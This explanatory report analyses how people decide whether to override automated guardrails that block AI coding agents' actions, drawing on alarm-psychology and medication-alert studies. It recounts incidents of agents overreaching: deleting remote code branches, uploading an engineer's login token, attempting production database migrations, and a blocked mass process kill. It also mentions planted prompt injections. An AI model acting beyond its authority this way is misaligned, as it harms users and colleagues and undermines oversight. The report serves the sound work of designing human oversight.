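# How human reviewers decide whether to override automated blocks on AI agent actions

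## What a reviewer of a blocked agent action decides

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and make payments. A person gives it a task in ordinary words, and the agent chooses the steps. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on a programmer's own machine, often with access to the servers and accounts the programmer uses.

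With that access, an agent's mistakes can do serious damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three cases from an internal incident log: an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to a company compute cluster, and an agent tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overreach, meaning the agent went beyond what the user had asked for or authorised.

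A guardrail is an automated check on an agent's chosen action before it runs. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands, and others are a second model that judges the proposed action. When a guardrail blocks an action, a person may be able to release it (let it run) or deny it (keep the block). Guardrails sometimes block safe actions and sometimes allow harmful ones, but a reviewer sees only the blocked actions. The reviewer can therefore correct a mistaken block or wrongly overturn a correct one, but can't stop harmful actions that the guardrail allowed.

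### "Cancel my job"

In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its log, a user works on a shared cluster, a pool of computers to which many people submit jobs. The user tells the agent "cancel my job" without naming the job. The agent lists the running jobs, picks the one whose name is the closest match, and issues a command to delete it, but the guardrail stops the command.

Anthropic's two reasons for the block are that the job may not be the one the user meant and that it may belong to someone else. Both concern missing information. The guardrail is a model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, and it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output of those commands. Anthropic withholds the output because a web page or file can contain planted instructions that would mislead the classifier. As a result, if the user never named the job, the classifier cannot distinguish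 an identifier the agent found in the cluster's list from one it made up. The agent may therefore have picked the right job despite the block.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier blocks changes to a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named. It also blocks the agent from deleting stateful resources that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name, but it lets the agent delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the same session. The same delete command can therefore be allowed or blocked depending on what came before it.

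The user now has to decide whether this is the job they meant and whether it is theirs to cancel. The job's name may be enough to answer the first question. For the second, they may need to check the cluster's record of who submitted the job. Asking whether deletion is dangerous in general doesn't help, because the user asked for a deletion.

### How an action reaches a person

The simplest arrangement is to ask a person about everything. Claude Code originally required approval for every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This arrangement survives as Manual mode, where the agent can read files freely but has to ask before most other actions. Payments often work this way too. In ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises each purchase with a fingerprint or face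 scan, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes. Such a permission prompt carries no information about risk, because it appears whether or not anything has judged the action risky. In Manual mode, the command to delete the job would appear among dozens of harmless ones, and users approve nearly all of them.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that asks the user for approval less often. The developer first labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the prototype's "action guard" asks the user a yes-or-no question. Scrolling a page never is, so it runs at once. Clicking a button might be, so a language model examines the particular click and decides whether the user must approve it. The guard cannot refuse an action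 itself and sends whatever it flags to the user. If the agent had tried to cancel the job by clicking a button on a web page, the model would have examined that click. The labels are based on whether an action can be undone, which is a good reason to pause before a deletion but doesn't help determine whose job the agent is cancelling.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier can block an action first, and the user gets involved later, if at all. Auto mode has been the starting mode for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans since August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Reads and most edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Nearly everything else gets a quick yes-or-no check, tuned to err towards blocking, and the classifier reasons at length only about actions that this check flags. After a block, the agent receives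 a refusal with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the boundary, then continues working. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the session count keeps running until it triggers a pause.

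In the original design, the agent also learned the reason for each block. But in recent versions, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier usually scores an action's severity without writing an explanation, and the reason shown is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". The user sees a short notice with that text and the tool's name, but not the command. The "Recently denied" list records the block, but it identifies a shell command by the agent's description of it. To read the command itself, the user has to find it in the conversation and sometimes expand a folded line.

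Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call", but the person deciding whether to overrule the classifier reads the agent's prose first. In the cluster example, the entry might well read "Cancel the user's job", which assumes the job is the user's even though that is in doubt.

The user can release the action by selecting it in the list and pressing a key, and Claude Code then tells the agent that it may retry the call. The user can also state the intention in the next message, but the message must be specific. Anthropic counts a request to force-push a particular branch as consent to overwrite its history, but does not count "clean up the repo". Adding a standing exception is a much larger step because it covers future actions that nobody has reviewed. The user cannot lift some blocks inside auto mode, such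 as a block on sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

When an agent runs unattended, no one is available to review a blocked action. Anthropic first wrote that Claude Code would end such a run once it reached the limit on blocks. According to the later documentation, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working.

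OpenAI's Codex runs by default in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and must ask to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature in which a second agent answers those requests instead of the user. The second agent typically reads the relevant tool output as well as the commands, which gives it more evidence than Anthropic's classifier has. In the cluster example, it could perhaps have read the job's owner from the cluster's own list, so a block from Auto-review would rest on different evidence from a block in Claude Code.

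When Auto-review denies a request, it returns a rationale, and the agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the current turn. To release a blocked action the user types a command, /approve, and picks from up to ten recent denials. The approval covers that exact action for one retry, and the retry goes through Auto-review again. The second agent takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if its policy puts that kind of action beyond the user's power to override. (OpenAI brought out a new version around the start of August 2026, so some of these details may have changed.)

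These designs greatly reduce a person's workload. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases, and the other three reached the user. The ratios depend heavily on the setting, but the person at the end of such a chain sees only the few, unusual actions that the guardrail refused and the agent could not do without.

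### Four outcomes and who pays for them

A reviewer can release or deny a blocked action, and the action can be harmful or fine, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for the cluster example.

| | The job is the user's, and the one they meant | The job is a colleague's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Release** | Right release: the job stops, at the cost of a moment's checking | Wrong release: the colleague loses the run |
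| **Deny** | Wrong denial: the job keeps running and the user has to cancel it another way | Right denial: the colleague notices nothing, and the user still has to find the right job |

A wrong denial mostly affects the user, and often not much. Anthropic reckons that it usually leads to a single retry, because the agent tends to find another way. But a wrong release can harm a colleague who was never part of the conversation and gets no prompt, and the loss can be far bigger than one job. Inside the company, Anthropic's classifier stopped a mass process kill across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster), along with queued deletions that, according to Anthropic, would have torn down training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs.

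Denying an action can also cause harm. If the user's job is writing corrupt data to a shared disk, a wrong denial lets the damage continue. Wrong denials may also weaken the guardrail over time. Trębacz and colleagues report that users who tire of restrictions switch to a mode without any, or write exceptions so broad that they cover almost everything; a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". They are criticizing manual approval, but wrong denials presumably have the same effect, and a user who turns the guardrail off also loses its correct blocks.

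One case does not fit the table neatly. An agent may try to delete a job that belongs to the user but isn't the one they meant, and the user, on seeing its name, may decide to delete it too. The block was right because the agent had no authority for that deletion until the user gave it, but allowing the deletion is now right as well. When the user is the reviewer, they can give the missing consent by approving the deletion, though they cannot consent for a colleague whose job would be deleted.

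### The user and the third party

The reviewer can be someone other than the person who set the task. According to *Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, developers can pass a paused action to an outside system, such as a Slack bot or an approval dashboard, which can return a decision later. A company could staff that dashboard with people who review a queue of blocked actions from many users.

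A third-party reviewer can read the request and the blocked command but can only guess what the user meant by "my job", and approving the command does not establish that the user wanted it. The reviewer may know the infrastructure much better than the user, though. A cluster administrator could probably find the job's owner in seconds and has standing to protect other people's work, but would not know which of the user's own two jobs to remove. Asking the user is often sensible, but it takes time and requires a review queue that allows responses other than release or deny.

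Users and queue reviewers also have different incentives. Users want their tasks done and are affected by every wrong denial. Queue reviewers gain nothing when a stranger's task continues and may be blamed for releasing something harmful, so they probably deny more often. This is a guess based on incentives, not a measured result.

Organisations also make some of these decisions in advance. In Claude Code, an administrator can set rules that block an action whatever the user wants. Softer rules leave the user some discretion, and Anthropic warns that even an exception added by an individual developer can override an organisation's soft rule.

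### Medication alerts as a comparison

Few experiments have studied people reviewing blocked agent actions. The best-studied comparison comes from medicine. If a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, the prescribing software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. An override may be right, since the recorded allergy may have been an upset stomach years ago and the patient may have taken the drug safely since. Researchers can count overrides in the software's logs. The medical evidence is useful because they can also ask independent experts to read the patient's record and judge whether each override was justified.

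In both situations, a busy person gets an automated warning that is often wrong and has to decide quickly whether to go ahead. The differences mostly make the agent reviewer's job harder.

The prescriber wrote the order that the alert questions. They know why they chose the drug, and an override defends a decision they have already thought about. The user in the cluster example wrote three words, and the agent chose the target. To release the deletion is to adopt someone else's choice, possibly without having seen it before. (There is something to set against this: a prescriber may be reluctant to admit a mistake, and the user has no such pride in a command the agent wrote.)

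The prescriber also knows the patient, so often has information the software lacks. Users of agents know what they wanted but may know very little about the state of the system the agent is acting on. A high share of justified overrides among prescribers would therefore be weak evidence of how often users are right to release a blocked action.

Effort also affects how often people override. A prescriber must respond to an alert before continuing, and can usually override it with a click, perhaps after giving a reason. In auto mode, the agent moves on after a block without waiting for a response, so a user who does nothing has in effect denied the action. To release it, the user has to notice a brief message and open a list, which people will do mainly when they miss something they wanted. Hospital override rates are therefore a poor forecast of release rates in products like these, though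 they may be a fair guide to what happens when repeated blocks bring the prompts back.

Medication alerts also exist mainly to catch honest mistakes. Anthropic designed its guardrail to guard against deliberate attacks too, in which text planted in a web page or file hijacks the agent. Someone reviewing an agent's action therefore sometimes has to consider that an attacker may have made it look reasonable, which a prescriber normally doesn't have to do with an order.

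All of this concerns the user who set the task. A third party reviewing a queue of blocked actions is more like a hospital pharmacist, who checks orders that other people wrote for patients the pharmacist may never have met, and who can call the prescriber when an order makes no sense.

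## How likely a blocked action is to be harmful, and when to release it

A block is evidence that an action is harmful, because a working guardrail blocks a larger share of harmful actions than of harmless ones. To estimate how likely a blocked action is to be harmful before examining it, a reviewer needs three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. The catch rate, s, is the share of harmful actions that the guardrail blocks, or one minus its miss rate. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

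### The precision of blocks

Out of all proposed actions, a share s·b are harmful and blocked, and a share f·(1−b) are harmless and blocked. The precision of blocks, p, is the harmful part of that total:

p = s·b / (s·b + f·(1−b))

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that a blocked action is harmful. Anthropic reports that the full pipeline in Claude Code's auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones. Its quick first check, used alone, would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of harmful ones. Anthropic doesn't report what share of all actions are harmful, so the example here uses an invented rate of 10 in every 10,000.

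The full pipeline blocks about 8 of the 10 harmful actions and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so p, the chance that a blocked action is harmful, is about 17%. The first check alone would block 9 of the 10 harmful actions but also 849 harmless ones, so p would be about 1%. The slower second stage prevents about 800 wrong blocks for each extra harmful action it lets through.

The calculation is easier with odds, the number of harmful actions divided by the number of harmless ones. A block multiplies the odds of harm by s/f, which is how many times more likely the guardrail is to block a harmful action than a harmless one. That ratio is about 208 for the full pipeline and 11 for the first check. If the odds are 10 to 9,990 before the full pipeline blocks an action, they are about 0.21 afterward, or roughly one harmful action for every five harmless ones.

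The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 (assumed) | Precision, full pipeline | Precision, first check alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 17% | 1% |
| 100 | 68% | 10% |

The guardrail is the same in all three rows. Two companies could run the same product and find that nearly all blocks are mistakes at one, while most are correct at the other.

The two error rates also come from different data. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but it measured misses on only 52 actions, from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Nine of the 52 were missed, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. Across that range, p only varies between 15% and 19%. An error in the false-positive rate would change p more. If the rate were 0.8% instead of 0.4%, p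 would fall to 9%. Anthropic does not explain how it established that the calls blocked in ordinary traffic were harmless. If some of those 40 or so calls were harmful, p is higher than estimated.

### Newer figures

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89%) in a test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic, and it gave no new false-positive rate. Using the 89% and the old false-positive rate of 0.4% in the formula raises p only from 17% to 18%.

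The same announcement cites blocks in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, as evidence that the classifier is useful. But mistakes alone could produce that figure, because with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

In OpenAI's test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of internal requests that users had approved. If the users were right, f is 0.9%. Auto-review also caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, according to *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a blog post about configuring Codex. These rates give an s/f of about 100, half of Anthropic's. The comparison is loose because the requests that reach Auto-review are probably riskier than the average action.

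### When the request is vague

Two independent tests found far worse results for requests that don't specify which target to act on, such as "cancel my job". For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files and remove code branches, and varied how exactly each request identified its targets. They ran Claude Code on the requests and used a language model to compare 253 attempted changes with a fixed list of permitted targets. The model's judgments matched a human's in 44 of 50 cases. Seven months later, for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests through newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and through Alibaba's Qwen Code.

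| Test | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked | s/f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Ji and colleagues) | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Claude Code, job cancellations only (Ji and colleagues) | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) | 4.5 |
| Claude Code (Yang and colleagues) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 1.3 |
| Codex (Yang and colleagues) | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 0.7 |
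| Qwen Code (Yang and colleagues) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 0.7 |

An s/f of 1 means that a block is no evidence of whether an action is harmful. In the April test, 56% of all changes and 55% of blocked changes were out of scope. Many of the changes were file edits, which skip the classifier, but excluding them does not improve the ratio. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the rates at which the guardrail blocked out-of-scope and authorised actions for any of the three products. The type of task mattered a lot, though. Of the blocked actions, 15 of 21 job cancellations were out of scope, compared with 1 of 14 service restarts.

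These cases are deliberately hard, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They are also slightly unfair as a test of the guardrails. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of their 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules stated in neither the request nor any tool output, such as a restriction to the user's own files, so nobody reading the conversation could have known them. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's classifier blocked 92% of the out-of-scope actions and only 2% of the authorised ones, so s/f was nearly 50.

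A vague request therefore makes harm more likely and the block less informative. The three agents proposed out-of-scope actions for 31% to 75% of the broadest requests, but for at most 3% of the requests that named their target. A reviewer facing a vague request should be wary mainly because the request is vague, and the block should make them only slightly warier. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) shows in a mathematical model that a person who trusts a poor decision aid too much, such as a weak warning, can be less accurate than with no aid.

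### The release threshold

Knowing p does not settle the decision, because a wrong release often costs far more than a wrong denial. Let L be the cost of a wrong release and D the cost of a wrong denial, and suppose that right decisions cost nothing. Releasing has an expected cost of p·L, and denying has an expected cost of (1−p)·D. Releasing is cheaper when p·L is less than (1−p)·D, which rearranges to:

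p < D / (D + L)

Roulston applies a similar comparison to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The villagers should run to help when the chance of a wolf, multiplied by the value of the sheep they would otherwise lose, is greater than the value of what they give up by running.

Suppose a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a wrong denial. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assumes this ratio rather than measuring it, in a model of a reviewer who tires. With L = 50 and D = 1, the reviewer should release an action only if p is below 1/51, or about 2%. If p is 17% after the block, they should deny unless they find evidence that the action is safe. That evidence must be about ten times as likely to turn up when the action is safe as when it is harmful, because it has to lower the odds of harm from 0.21 to the threshold of D/L, or 0.02.

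The ratio of L to D should depend on the action. If the worst outcome is that someone has to rerun a short test, L might be only five times D. The threshold is then about 17%, and almost any reassuring detail would justify a release. For a training run that has occupied hundreds of GPUs for weeks, L might be thousands of times D, and the reviewer would need something close to confirmation from the run's owner before releasing the action.

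In the "cancel my job" case, suppose the user looks up the job in the cluster's records and finds it under their own name, with no similar job beside it. Suppose they would find this in 80% of cases where the agent picked the right job and 4% of cases where it picked the wrong one. This finding is then 20 times more likely if the deletion is safe. The odds of harm fall from 0.21 to about 0.01, and p falls to about 1%, which is below the threshold, so the user should release the action.

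This answer depends on starting at 17%. If the user starts from the job cancellations that Ji and colleagues tested, where 71% of blocks were correct, the same evidence lowers p only to 11%, and the block should stay. To justify release, the evidence would have to be about 125 times likelier if the deletion is safe than if it is harmful. Comparing the job's full identifier with the one the user had in mind might well be strong enough, but a matching name and owner might not be.

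The evidence also has to be new. Anthropic's classifier had already read the user's request when it blocked the deletion, so the user can't count the words "cancel my job" again as a reason to release it. The classifier had not seen the cluster's records, so those do count. If Auto-review had made the block and had already seen the owner's name, the same lookup would be worth less. (A user who knows which job they meant has evidence that neither guardrail had.)

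The rule can also include the time spent checking. At a p of 17%, denying without a check leads to an average loss of 0.83, in units of D, while releasing without one leads to an average loss of about 8.6. A check that established whether the action was harmful would be worthwhile if the time it took represented a loss of less than 0.83, slightly less than the loss from one wrong denial. Looking up a job's owner in a few seconds is easily worthwhile, but reading logs for an hour to save the agent one retry is not.

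### Blocks and permission prompts

A reviewer should start with a different estimate of risk for a permission prompt than for a block, even when both show the same command. A prompt in Manual mode carries no information about risk, so the reviewer should start from the base rate, which in the example is 0.1%, far below the 2% threshold. On these numbers, a user who sees nothing unusual in a routine prompt is right to approve it, and approving nearly all prompts is not by itself evidence of carelessness. After a block, the user should start at 17%, and seeing nothing unusual is no longer enough reason to approve. Users who have approved hundreds of prompts are used to treating it as enough.

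Claude Code can make this difference hard to see, because permission prompts return after three blocks in a row. If the agent then retries an action the classifier just blocked, the prompt looks routine, but the user should start from the higher probability of harm. They should not count the three blocks as independent warnings, because the same classifier was probably evaluating similar attempts using much the same information.

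Users mostly look at a block when they notice that something they wanted is missing, so the blocks they consider releasing are probably harmless more often than the overall precision suggests, though it is unclear by how much.

### How people respond to alarms that are often false

Few reviewers will know s, f or b. They are more likely to form an impression of how often blocks are right. Psychologists have studied how people use such impressions in experiments with alarms, where responding to an alarm is like keeping a block and ignoring it is like releasing the action.

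Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched the share of alarms they answered to the share that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. When half the alarms were true, for example, they answered roughly half. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

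Matching the share of alarms you answer to the share that are true is a poor policy if you can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time. The loss from matching is much bigger when one kind of error is far worse than the other. Suppose 17 of 100 blocked actions are harmful, and releasing a harmful action is 50 times as bad as denying a harmless one, which causes a loss of D. Denying all 100 would cause a total loss of about 83D. A reviewer who denied a random 17 and released the rest would let through about 14 harmful actions, for a total loss of around 725D. Real reviewers can look at each action, so their releases would not be random, but a reviewer who releases most blocked actions because most blocks are wrong is making the same mistake.

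The students also made little allowance for what was at stake. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation apparently based on the same experiment, reports that an alarm's importance had a significant but modest effect on response rates. Under the release rule, a large change in L should change the decision a great deal.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found less matching when they looked at people individually. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while monitoring the quality of a simulated chemical product. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and went off for 40% of good ones. The five groups differed only in the share of faulty containers, which changed the alarm's precision from 10% to 90%. The students practised with feedback, saw a table of the alarm's true record,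 and then made 200 decisions without being able to check the alarms.

By the second half of the experiment, students in the 10% group were answering about 16% of alarms, and those in the 70% and 90% groups were answering almost all. Of the 56 students, 35 either answered at least nine outputs in ten or ignored at least nine in ten, although the averages for the less precise alarms look like matching. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. These results may differ from those of Bliss and colleagues partly because these students had unusually good information about their alarm.

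The students who ignored nearly every alarm were being sensible. They lost two points whether they missed a real problem or responded to a false alarm, so responding made sense only when an alarm was more than 50% likely to be right. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic. But if missing a real problem is 50 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, even an alarm that is right 10% of the time deserves a response. Reviewers of agent actions could easily start ignoring blocks too, since most of the blocks they see may be wrong, but for them the habit would be harmful. Security analysts already work in these conditions. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that often more than 95% of the alarms from intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for attacks, are false.

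People can also err by heeding warnings they should ignore. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer had students sort items in a simulated factory with the help of a warning light. They improved with practice and partly adjusted to how valid the warning was, but they kept responding to a warning that carried no information. Reviewers might likewise defer to blocks on vague requests, where a block may be almost no evidence of harm.

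### Compliance and reliance

An alarm also affects what people do while it is silent. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, taking no precautions while it stays silent. For a user of a coding agent, compliance means keeping a block, and reliance means not inspecting the actions the guardrail allowed. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance only on how often it is right to stay silent. In the example with 10 harmful actions, the full pipeline allows about 9,950 actions, of which fewer than 2 are harmful, so heavy reliance would be justified even though most blocks are wrong.

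Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested whether people distinguish between the two. They showed 60 students blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and asked whether a 3 was present. In some sets of trials, a cue appeared first, red for a 3 and green for none. The researchers varied the precision of one colour while holding the other at 90%, and measured how much each cue changed students' readiness to report a 3 compared with trials without cues.

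Compliance with red cues was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, as it should be. Reliance on green cues, however, suffered from false alarms. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students gave no weight to green cues, even though these were right 90% of the time. A user who sees many wrong blocks might similarly start to inspect actions that the guardrail was right to allow, and would then have less time to review the blocks. The groups had only 15 students each, and half of the grids contained a 3, whereas harmful actions normally make up a far smaller share of what agents do.

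### Whether false alarms do more damage than misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared false alarms and misses directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no aid to warn them, and a quarter had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One group's aid made 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other's made 32 misses and no false alarms.

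| Aid | Sensitivity in detecting failures (d′, higher is better) | Average response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

False alarms hurt performance more than misses did on both measures, and students whose aid produced false alarms did worse than students with no aid. Even when the alarm was true, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, against 0.37 seconds in the group whose aid was prone to misses. Dixon and colleagues suggest that they were checking the gauge before they answered, but they still went along with 35% of the false alarms. They also steered worse than the students with a perfect aid while the alarm was silent, which fits the loss of reliance that Wiczorek and colleagues found. The joystick results did not clearly differ between the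 two faulty aids, and with eight students or fewer in each group, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The result gives designers a reason to keep wrong blocks rare and supports Anthropic's decision to add a second stage that removes most of them. But it does not show that a guardrail should accept more misses in exchange. The experiment measured speed and accuracy, and a missed failure led only to a wrong answer. The students also had at least 18 seconds to notice failures their aid had missed, and they caught 95% of them. When a guardrail misses a harmful deletion, the command runs at once, and the user may find out only after the data is gone.

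## How often clinicians override medication alerts, and how often they are right

In the alarm experiments, the researchers knew which alarms were true because they had programmed them. In hospitals, researchers have to work out afterwards whether an override was right. The software's log records only that the order went through, and if a doctor overrides an allergy alert and the patient comes to no harm, the doctor may have been right or lucky.

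### How researchers judge an override

To judge whether an override was right, researchers first write criteria for each type of alert. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018) counted an allergy override as wrong if the patient had the recorded allergy, the reaction was a true immune reaction such as anaphylaxis, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and the patient was not undergoing desensitisation (supervised exposure to build up tolerance). Overriding a penicillin alert would therefore count as right if the patient had safely taken amoxicillin since the reaction.

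Two people, usually pharmacists or physicians, then read the patient's chart separately and apply the criteria. They settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person. The two reviewers in the study by Rehr and colleagues agreed in 94% of cases, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

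A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These reviewers judged 66% of overrides appropriate. Two people who each gave that verdict at random 66% of the time would agree on about 55% of cases (0.66² + 0.34²). The reviewers agreed on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 0.87.

A high kappa shows that reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be bad. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), six clinicians revised their criteria until they agreed on more than 90% of a trial sample of 50 overrides, which partly explains their final kappa of 0.93.

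A clinician can be right to override a correct alert. The alert may follow the software's rules but still give poor advice for the patient, because those rules leave out most of what is in the chart. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 307 alerts at two Saudi hospitals and found that the software had followed its own rules in 80% of cases and that the doctors had been right to override in 79%. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) also separates an alert's content from its relevance to the patient.

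### How widely the results vary

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97. Only 15 of the 23 studies have a figure for appropriateness in the review's table. Broken down by type of alert, those figures look like this:

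| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

(The review's own summary puts the top of the range for appropriate interaction overrides at 95% and the bottom for allergy overrides at 63%. Both numbers appear in its table as override rates, so they are probably slips.)

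Override rates vary partly because some kinds of alert are wrong more often than others. At the Saudi hospitals, a doctor who wanted nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could flag each extra tablet as a duplicate. Nearly every override of such an alert would be right. Allergy alerts can also be wrong, because allergy records are often inaccurate or out of date. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which independent reviewers judged over 96% of overrides appropriate. A common reason was that the patient had already tolerated the drug.

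Two of the studies in the review took place in intensive care at the same hospital, Brigham and Women's in Boston. In 2009–2011, when the hospital used its own carefully tuned software, reviewers judged 27% of kidney alert overrides appropriate. In 2016–2017, after it had switched to a commercial system, reviewers judged 87.5% appropriate. The increase probably reflects the change in alerts more than better judgment by doctors. Half of the overrides in the later study concerned electrolytes such as potassium. The old system had shown no alerts for these, and the researchers considered the new ones clinically insignificant.

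So a system with more false alarms makes the people who override it look better. If a guardrail blocks many harmless actions by AI agents, most releases would likewise be right even if the reviewers barely looked. A high share of correct releases would then reflect the guardrail's low precision more than the reviewers' skill.

### What counts as appropriate

The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends heavily on the criteria. The 0% in the table for drug interactions comes from Rehr and colleagues, who examined only overrides for which the doctor had picked the reason "Inaccurate warning". All 15 drug-interaction overrides failed because the criteria counted an override as wrong if the interaction put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm. In another study by some of the same researchers, in what appear to be the same six intensive care units and over an overlapping period,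 reviewers judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate. The two studies covered different overrides, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap, but either figure alone would give a very misleading picture of these doctors.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. The practices' software had already been tuned to show fewer false drug interaction alerts, but prescribers still overrode 60% of the 24,849 alerts they received over three years. From the prescribers who received at least 20 alerts, the researchers chose the 62 with the highest override rates and sampled eight overrides from each. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate.

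If frequent overriders are more careless than their colleagues, 68.2% is too low an estimate for all clinicians. Cho and colleagues found little difference between the two groups for kidney alerts in the same practices. Reviewers judged 28% of overrides appropriate among the most frequent overriders and 32% among the rest.

The method for judging whether an override was appropriate is a bigger problem. A panel first judged the drug pair without reading the patient's chart. It classed the override as inappropriate if the pair was known to cause, for example, sharp falls in blood pressure. But overrides went to chart review if the prescriber had answered that the patient already tolerated the combination, that there was no reasonable alternative, or simply "other".

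The published counts suggest that this rule decided many of the ratings. All 78 overrides marked "already tolerated" and all 80 marked "other" with no explanation were among the 338 rated appropriate. At least 146 of the 158 inappropriate overrides came from prescribers who had said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose.

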